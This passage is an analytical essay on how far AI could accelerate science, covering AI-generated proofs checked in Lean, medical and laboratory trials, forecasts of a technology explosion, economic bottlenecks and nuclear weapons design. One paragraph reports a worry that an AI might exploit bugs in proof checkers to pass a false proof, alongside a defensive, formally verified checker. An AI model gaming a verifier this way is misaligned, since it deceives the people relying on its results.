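The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the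 library's statement, and several independently written programs confirmed that the proof is valid. One of those programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Even proof checkers need maintenance. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that people used them to find several in Lean and other proof checkers. Some mathematicians worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. In response, he wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. A field without formal logic cannot make its checks that secure.

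Alpöge contributed a great deal. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. So AI was already producing a lot of new mathematics with little help, but an expert still made a difference on the hardest problem.

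A month earlier, on 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in theoretical computer science, is false. A computer had checked the proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies many conditions, each involving three of the variables. With n variables there are 2^n combinations. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but under the hypothesis the time required must still grow exponentially with n.

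Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In the title, 2^o(n) means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000, but even 2^100 is far too many for any computer. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People contributed afterwards, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

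Observers disagree about what such results imply for other fields. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, is doubtful. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus points out that the proof depended on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines that people had built over years. Marcus expects neither to be much use in biology, business or robotics, where formal checking is difficult, and compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else.

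The comparison with Deep Blue is unconvincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model. The point about the library is much better, since most sciences have nothing like it, and no amount of skill at mathematics would create a formal account of how the liver works. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that success depends on testing, but they disagree about how much of the world people can test in this way. AI research is easier to test than most fields because a developer can measure whether a new algorithm trains a better model.

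### Proving and explaining

Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true. Lean can check a proof, but no program can grade an explanation in the same way. The Riemann proof therefore lets us compare an AI's skill at proving with its skill at explaining on the same piece of mathematics.

Quanta Magazine reports that the outline in Alpöge's announcement made no sense to experts in the field, one of whom said it read "like it was written by an insane person". Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been trying to write a more readable version with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the theorem to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. His computer checks of the Lean code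 had finished the day before without errors.

A computer can also measure the length of a proof, and the length came down fast. By 25 November one version had 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that making the proof intelligible may take years, according to Torres's summary of his remarks. People often need years to digest a difficult proof, so it is too early to say that AI is bad at explaining this one. But within a week AI had helped to prove the theorem and check the proof, and nobody could yet explain it properly.

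AI has made progress on at least one hard-to-define skill, judging what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. AI research is a good field for learning such judgement because somebody can run the experiment and see which decision was better. A historian who chooses one question over another may never find out where the other would have led.

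### Medicine

In medicine, old cases can serve as tests because doctors have already recorded what was wrong with the patient. Microsoft AI used such cases in a study it published in *Science* in October 2026 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians were right 47% of the time.

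These are large differences on work unrelated to AI research, and they are the best evidence here that AI's abilities reach well beyond mathematics and code. The system made its diagnoses without help, but in every case doctors had already examined a real patient and written down what they found. A patient in a clinic may forget a symptom or describe it badly. The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage, because a generalist with a baffling patient would normally ask a specialist.

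Trials with real patients give firmer evidence, but the largest reveals little about self-improving AI. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*), radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

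Here the AI was a specialised program for reading mammograms. It could not write code, and doctors remained responsible for decisions. The women were screened in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. So AI can be very useful in medicine without any carry-over from AI research. The researchers then had to wait to see who developed cancer, so the most trustworthy check in medicine took years, whereas the Riemann proof took minutes.

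### Biology and materials at the bench

Laboratory work also requires physical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. Those models could answer difficult written questions about biology, so the result is a reason not to read too much into exam scores. Much of what a novice lacks is practice with the equipment, which a chatbot cannot provide.

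The trial does not show that AI is useless in biology. Its participants were beginners, and an experienced biologist might get far more out of the same advice. The models are also more than a year old, which is a long time at AI's present pace of improvement. Better models might notice a beginner's mistakes from a photograph, or direct a robot to do the work instead.

Robots can do the manual work of experiments, but the results still have to be checked. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues described an automated laboratory in California that had apparently made about 40 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) went through the products one by one and concluded that none was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, but the automated analysis of X-ray patterns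 used to identify the products was unreliable. An AI that learned from this laboratory would have learned from wrong answers marked as correct.

Even so, ambitions for the field are very high. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They think AI is beginning to show promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, but in February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough. A computer can calculate many properties of a material before anyone makes it, so Cunningham and colleagues expect computational chemistry to move earlier than most laboratory science, but someone must still make the material to check the calculations.

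### How far to trust the pattern

AI has done the most, and needed the least help, in fields where a computer can check whether an answer is right. It also does well in medicine when good records supply the answers. There is much less evidence that it does well at hands-on laboratory work or at tasks such as explanation, where people may disagree about what counts as success. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues suggested a similar pattern, in which a narrow acceleration might solve old puzzles in mathematics while messier fields moved slowly. The Riemann proof came two months later, but AI had been settling open mathematical problems since May, which made the prediction easier.

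Part of the pattern may come from comparing AI systems of different ages. The mathematical results used models from the autumn of 2026, the biology trial used models from mid-2025, and the mammography program was older still. Because clinical and laboratory trials take so long, their published results will always involve older AI than those in mathematics. AI's results in biology would probably look somewhat better if researchers could test the newest models there as quickly as they can in mathematics.

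Mathematics may also be ahead partly because AI companies have chosen to work on it so hard, since a proof of a famous theorem brings publicity and is easy to check. Forecasts about particular fields have been poor. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. Confident predictions that biology will be slow could be wrong too.

None of these cases tests carry-over directly, because developers trained the AI with all of these fields in mind. The argument about self-improvement depends on whether AI that gets better at AI research also gets better in other fields. A company could test this by giving one copy of a model extra training on AI research alone and comparing it with an unchanged copy on medical cases, laboratory planning and legal work. If the extra training improved performance on all three, Good's inference from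 designing machines to mastering every science would look much more reasonable. If it improved only programming and mathematics, an intelligence explosion could begin inside an AI company while progress in most other sciences still had to wait for data.

For now, skill at improving AI looks very likely to carry over to mathematics and software, because those fields use the same skills and the same kind of checking as AI research. Diagnosis and computational chemistry are plausible next. In laboratory biology and in work that depends on contested judgements, an AI that is better at AI research would first have to find a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which might take many experiments.

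## How fast could science and technology as a whole advance?

If AI overcomes these difficulties and can do the thinking in every field as well as the best human experts, it could read the whole literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. Lab work, clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory review would still take time. The speed of science would depend on how much research time goes into thinking, and on how far better thinking can shorten the rest.

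MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the best-known case for a very large speed-up. They expect a technology explosion, a large acceleration of research across many fields caused by AI doing the work of researchers. Their benchmark is "a century in a decade", meaning that technology advances as far in ten years as it otherwise would in a hundred. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast, starting in 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place late that year, and people would walk on the moon in mid-1929.

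### A century in a decade

The research effort of the world's human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much, could grow about 25-fold a year. They get that figure by multiplying two trends from early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

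This growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny part of the world's research, but that stage would be short. If AI started at a millionth of the human total and grew 25-fold a year, it would match all human researchers in a little over four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this point parity and think we are fairly likely to reach it within a decade or two. A year after parity, AI would be doing 25 times as much research as humans.

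One estimate of how much research a century of progress takes applies an equation of the same form as Jones's to technology as a whole. It sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues, so the returns to research, r = λ/β, are about 0.31. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore brings less than a third of a doubling in technology. If the number of human researchers grows 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year and becomes about 3.5 times as productive over a century.

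Making a century of progress in ten years requires much more than ten times as many researchers. Progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as many (10^(1/0.75)), because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Problems also get harder ten times as quickly, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies the requirement by another 29 over the decade. The total is about 620 times today's effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the requirement would be roughly a thousandfold if the effort built up gradually instead of starting with a jump.

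Their conservative scenario provides far more than that. They assume AI reaches parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing. Each year, better algorithms still make AI 2.5 times as efficient, and the number of chips for running it doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, and the equation gives more than three hundred years of progress.

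This scenario does not require an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. It even assumes that algorithms improve more slowly than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse think research effort might grow a hundred-trillion-fold in the decade if AI did speed up its own development, but their case for a technology explosion requires only a small fraction of that growth. So someone who agrees with Thorstad that self-improvement will fade could still expect a technology explosion.

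### What the estimate depends on

The result depends most on how fast AI research effort grows after parity. If effort grows fivefold a year, the equation gives about three centuries of progress in the decade. Growth of 2.2-fold a year gives about one century, and 1.5-fold gives less than 40 years.

The assumed growth includes doubling the number of chips every year for ten years. That thousandfold increase is hard to reconcile with a power shortage severe enough to stop the growth of training runs. Developers can run AI across many sites more easily than they can split up a single training run, but a thousand times as many chips would still need new factories and power stations. If the number of chips stayed fixed and only the algorithms improved, the decade would produce roughly 125 years of progress.

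This calculation also treats research as pure thought, so MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version that gives thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3. If AI thinking grows ten-million-fold while the laboratories stay as they are, the equation gives about 170 years of progress. Fixing the number of chips as well lowers this to about 70. Their conclusion holds under either constraint alone, but not under both.

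A weighted product of this kind is still generous, because it lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of equipment. It implies that biology could advance at any speed with only one microscope in the world, if enough AI systems analysed the images. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher formula, in which AI researchers first take on the work they can easily divide up, and each further tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then raises the rate from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, which is 13 times today's pace, but only by the end of the decade. The average over the ten years is about 10.6% a year, which amounts to 70 years of progress at today's pace, before accounting for problems getting harder. They concede that under this formula, a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly the outcome.

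They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The growth rates are high enough that this conclusion could still hold if their numbers were well off. It is much less secure if thinking cannot replace equipment and experiments past a certain point.

### Factories that build factories

More equipment would help, and AI might help to make it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology explosion to cause an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories and robots, and physical production grows rapidly. In the past, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran out of people to run them. That limit would disappear if AI could replace human guidance and robots could do the manual work. Robots could mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots, and build the power stations and chip factories that AI needs.

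If an automated factory takes two years to build another like itself, and the owners use three-quarters of their factories to build more, the number of factories rises by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. Two years is a plausible construction time, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could do the work of five people earning $50,000 a year each, and would recover its cost in under six months.

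The second estimate holds only for the first robots. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, leaving less profit to fund more of them. The estimate also assumes a robot that can do the whole job, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse said early-2025 robots had the general dexterity of an extremely drunk person. They expect a fairly gradual start, with people building the first capable robots under AI direction. Robot costs should then fall as production grows, as happened with solar panels, whose price has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

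They point to living things as evidence of the fastest growth that might be possible. Fruit flies have brains, digestion and moving parts, and in good conditions their total mass can double in less than a week, so complicated machinery can copy itself quickly. But this is weak evidence of how fast factories could multiply in the next few decades, because a fly feeds on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while a factory needs ore, refined metals and thousands of specialised components.

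Even a successful industrial explosion might leave research short of equipment. If the stock of factories doubles every two and a half years, it grows about sixteenfold in a decade, while AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the conservative scenario. There would be far more laboratories than today, but they would still be extremely scarce relative to the amount of AI research effort.

### The part that does not speed up

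Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to any research project. If AI cuts a share s of a project's time to zero but cannot shorten the rest, the project runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is twice as fast if s is 50% and five times as fast if s is 80%. Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the time.

Suppose researchers spend ten years developing a new battery material. Five of those years go to reading, planning and analysing data, and the other five go to five rounds of experiments, each of which takes a year because the researchers have to wear the batteries out. Instant thinking would remove only the years of reading, planning and analysis, so the project would run twice as fast.

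Optimists reply that the researchers could need fewer than five rounds. With more equipment, they could learn more from each round by testing a thousand materials instead of ten. An AI could also choose the experiments better. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when experiments are the scarce resource, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the most informative ones and analysing the results. If these changes cut five rounds to two, the project takes two years, a fivefold speed-up.

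Computer simulation could remove another round by ruling out bad materials, which would shorten the project to one year and raise the speed-up to tenfold. Someone might also redesign the test. If a month of harsh treatment predicted a year of normal wear, the whole project would take a month.

So s reflects how people organise projects today and is not fixed by nature. But running experiments in parallel does not help when researchers need the result of one to design the next. A simulation is only as good as the measurements it is based on, and researchers have to run the month-long test alongside the year-long one at least once to find out whether the shorter test is reliable. The first project to use a new shortcut therefore gains less from it than later projects do.

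### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has thought about these conditions in more detail than most optimists. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much difference the extra intelligence would make. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence is worth little where something else is in short supply. He lists five such things:

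- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would not supply the measurements.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a vastly better computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
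- *Constraints from people.* Laws, habits and the rights of patients rule out some of the fastest methods.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and chips can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expects the first four to loosen with time, as AI invents new kinds of experiment or helps improve the rules for trials. For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, since that would require many experiments and new instruments to work the first time. He also thinks self-improvement will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because an even more intelligent AI would face the same delays.

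Amodei's main evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the natural system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If the idea was what they lacked, more and better minds could have supplied it sooner. Amodei adds that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that these discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments.

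The example is a good one, but it comes from a list of successes, and in hindsight it is easy to see which neglected observation mattered. Biologists in 1990 had thousands of neglected observations, and somebody would have had to test many that led nowhere. Even an AI that connects facts better than people do would produce more promising ideas than laboratories could test.

Others think Amodei is too cautious. *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, because the AI systems in question would be better than people at finding ways round them. But the reply does not show that such ways exist, and a tenfold speed-up already assumes that AI will find many of them.

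### A new drug

How much AI could speed up drug development depends on the project. The table uses round figures for a drug that takes twelve years today. The middle column assumes that AI does all the thinking instantly but leaves the tests as they are. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish, and the last column shows one way that could happen.

| Stage | Today | Instant thinking | Large, quick effect |
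|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 3 years | none | none |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1.5 years | 3 months |
| Trials in people | 6 years | 5.5 years | 8 months |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 1 year | 1 month |
| Total | 12 years | 8 years | 12 months |
| Speed-up | | 1.5-fold | 12-fold |

Most of the difference comes from the trials. Amodei points out that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. AI could therefore shorten trials by designing drugs that work better, without any change to the rules.

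Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of what is possible. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But conditions were unusually favourable. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials could count enough infections within months, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and researchers had been working on mRNA for decades. A drug meant to prevent dementia has none of these advantages, and its trials could take years because participants may stay healthy that long with or without it. Amodei acknowledges this problem for anti-ageing drugs, which would need an early measurement that reliably predicts the later benefit.

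A field can also speed up even if each project in it takes as long as before. If drugs still took twelve years to develop but companies started ten times as many each year, then twelve years later ten times as many would reach patients each year. Choosing better drugs to test would increase the number further. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so an AI that raised the success rate to one in two would yield five times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials and patients.

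This kind of gain arrives late, and it cannot replace a century of progress, in which each generation of treatments builds on what doctors learned from the one before. If each drug took twelve years to develop, none begun at parity would reach patients within the decade, but if each took one year, there would be time for ten generations. Medicine could see something like Amodei's compressed century if AI finds drugs with large effects and quick ways to measure those effects. Diseases where it does not could see a much smaller speed-up.

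### From discovery to everyday use

Doctors tend to prescribe a drug once it has passed its trials, which Amodei counts as an advantage of medicine. Most inventions take longer to be adopted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for slow change on this delay. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades.

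"AI as Normal Technology" separates three stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Its main historical example is electric power, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant new ways of hiring, training and managing workers.

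Safety slows the development of products too. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass people at board games. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces data that improves the driving further, but that loop took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Mistakes can also be deadly in hospitals, where a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases after looking accurate in its developer's tests. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

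Narayanan and Kapoor point out that learning which drugs or economic policies work requires experiments on people. They think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up these experiments rapidly.

The historical delay of 40 years fits the spread of products better than it fits research. A discovery advances knowledge as soon as one laboratory makes it, even if nobody else changes how they work. Organisations with a strong reason to adopt AI can also move fast, as OpenAI did with its coding agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI is a software company and was using its own software, so hospitals and building firms will surely be slower. But its example shows that adoption doesn't always take 40 years.

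The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that held them, an AI able to do a manager's work might plan its own introduction, though people would still have to agree to the plan. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor again list building products, reorganising work and regulation among the limits. Of these, only building products is mainly a matter of skill.

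### Weak links

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled how these delays add up across a whole economy. They treated production and research as long lists of tasks that machines gradually take over. In their model, the tasks people still do can hold back growth however productive the machines become, but growth can also explode if AI automates everything, including the search for new ideas.

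Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. They call the tasks "weak links", because total output depends mostly on the scarcest. Unlimited software is of limited use to a builder who has no bricks. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as the one for the battery project. Jones and Tonetti think a σ of 0.3 is more realistic, which makes the gains even smaller.

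How much AI could raise output by automating part of the economy depends on how easily what that part produces can replace other goods and services. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by at most about 2% if σ is one-half or less. All the work a person could do at a computer makes up about a third of the economy, by one estimate. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is one-half, and would more than triple output if σ is three-quarters. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for an economy with advanced AI.

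MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the weak-links argument that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field. They argue that even if medicine and particle physics stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could add up to a century's worth. But the result depends on how the average is taken. If AI makes half the economy a hundred times as productive and leaves the other half unchanged, a simple average rises about fiftyfold. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves (σ) is one-half, output slightly less than doubles.

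Both sums are correct, but they measure different things. Something like the average makes sense for knowledge, since a century's worth of progress in mathematics is a real advance even if houses take as long to build as ever. The weak-link sum is more accurate for living standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse state their target in terms of productivity, so by their own measure they give the slow fields too little weight.

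Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up the search for ideas, which then speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If people never stop doing 5% of the tasks, output still rises a great deal, but growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

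The historical evidence for weak links is fairly strong. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in American productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved as much as they did. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

History is a weaker guide to how quickly the remaining weak links will be automated. In the past, engineers automated a few tasks at a time with purpose-built machines, but a general AI with capable robots could take over many kinds of work within a few years. For this reason, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the model version it discusses. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk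 past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. An economist who assumes that people will keep some essential tasks and an AI developer who assumes that they won't can agree on every equation and still make very different forecasts.

So far, the productivity figures look more like the economists' slow scenario. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth in the decade after 2024 range from less than 0.1 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 0.7 points, by Aghion and Simon Bunel. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about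 11 points. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Charles Jones still expected modest effects in the medium term, though he accepted that AI itself would keep improving very quickly.

Longer-term data support the same conclusion. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged. This is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, because their low value of r already reflects it. Their argument depends on a ten-million-fold increase in research effort, and a fourfold increase cannot show what that would do. Data from 2024 also cannot test a claim about AI that matches human researchers in every field. These figures are evidence against the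 view that present AI will transform the economy within a year or two, but they do not settle MacAskill and Moorhouse's larger prediction.

Weak links slow down the benefits of AI more than the dangers. A vaccine helps people only if every step works, from design to delivery, whereas an attacker can do harm by breaking a single step. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an AI with superhuman skill at software alone could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it had automated enough of the economy to make people much richer.

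## Would such a system build better nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are a good test of the claim that AI would improve everything, because engineers have been improving them for eighty years and historians can say which improvements mattered. People often say that nuclear weapons cannot invent more powerful nuclear weapons, which implies that AI could and that the extra power would matter. A better weapon might be more powerful, but it might also be lighter, cheaper, more accurate or harder for an enemy to destroy. Strategists worry most about a country getting better at finding and destroying its opponent's weapons, which depends very little on the bomb itself.

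### Bigger explosions

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT. In October 1961, the Soviet Union tested the Tsar Bomba, which had a yield of 50 million tons, or 50 megatons (Wellerstein, 2021). In sixteen years, explosive power had grown about 2,500-fold since Nagasaki. Nobody has tested a bigger bomb since, and in 2021 the largest in the American arsenal had a yield of 1.2 megatons.

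Bombs stopped getting bigger for reasons other than physics. The Tsar Bomba was designed for 100 megatons, but its makers halved its power for the test to reduce fallout. In 1954 Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, told a secret meeting about plans for a 10,000-megaton weapon, which shocked the other scientists there. The US Air Force looked into a 1,000-megaton weapon and concluded in 1959 that using one might be feasible but was not desirable, since the radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's territory. So weapons scientists have believed since the 1950s, without any help from AI, that they could make far bigger explosions than anyone has set off.

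The biggest bombs were unattractive because blast spreads in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the energy. By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does moderate damage out to about 15 kilometres and a 100-megaton bomb out to about 33. Ten times the energy damages less than five times the area, while ten 10-megaton bombs could damage ten times the area. By the same rule, the 2,500-fold increase in yield from Nagasaki to the Tsar Bomba enlarged the area of blast damage only about 180-fold. Heat from the explosion reaches further than this rule suggests, but a bomb's weight rises roughly in line with its yield, and one enormous bomb is much harder to deliver than several smaller ones.

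Better aim also reduced the need for yield. Against a hardened missile silo, halving the distance by which a weapon misses is as effective as multiplying its yield by eight. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that accurate missiles let militaries replace warheads of several megatons with ones of a few hundred kilotons or less.

Some commanders wanted superbombs. The American bomber force made a 60-megaton weapon its top priority in 1957, and in 1963 the Secretary of Defense asked for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. Later that year the Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and an explosion of that size is too large to contain underground. The treaty therefore stopped development while some demand remained, but the demand was weak. In 1962 a scientist at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, reported that the military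 would like a few very large bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons". An AI might design a still larger bomb, but hardly any military planner now needs one.

### Lighter weapons and scarce material

The explosive power of a nuclear weapon has no obvious ceiling, but its explosive power per kilogram does. The Hiroshima bomb produced about 0.003 kilotons per kilogram. According to Wellerstein, the weapon designer Theodore Taylor wrote in 1987 that the best American weapons had reached about 6 kilotons per kilogram, well over a thousand times as much, and were probably close to the practical limit. Completely fusing a kilogram of the usual fuel releases about 50 kilotons, so even an impossible weapon that was all fuel and fused completely would yield only about eight times as much per kilogram as the best real one. Most warheads fall well short of the record. In *Design of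 a modern thermonuclear weapon*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials gives a typical figure of one kiloton per kilogram.

Demand for higher yield per kilogram also ran out before engineers reached the physical limit. In 1962 American scientists thought they might get 50 megatons from a bomb weighing 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kilotons per kilogram, but nobody built it. An AI might find the remaining factor of two, and a lighter warhead would let a missile fly further or carry more of them. A military would welcome that, but missiles can already carry several warheads each, so the gain would be small compared with those of the 1940s and 1950s.

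The hydrogen bomb is the best historical example of how much a new idea can improve a weapon. Wellerstein (2026), in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*, notes that the basic idea dated from 1942 but remained a long-term project until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American physicists had a workable design by the spring of 1951, and their first test, in November 1952, yielded 10 megatons. A more capable mind might well have found that design years earlier.

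Such a system would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials that sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Producing them takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive, slow to build and difficult to hide. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on such plants. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might work out secrets of weapons physics without anyone stealing a design. This would remove one obstacle for a country that wants its first bomb, but the country would still lack the fissile material, which international inspectors track.

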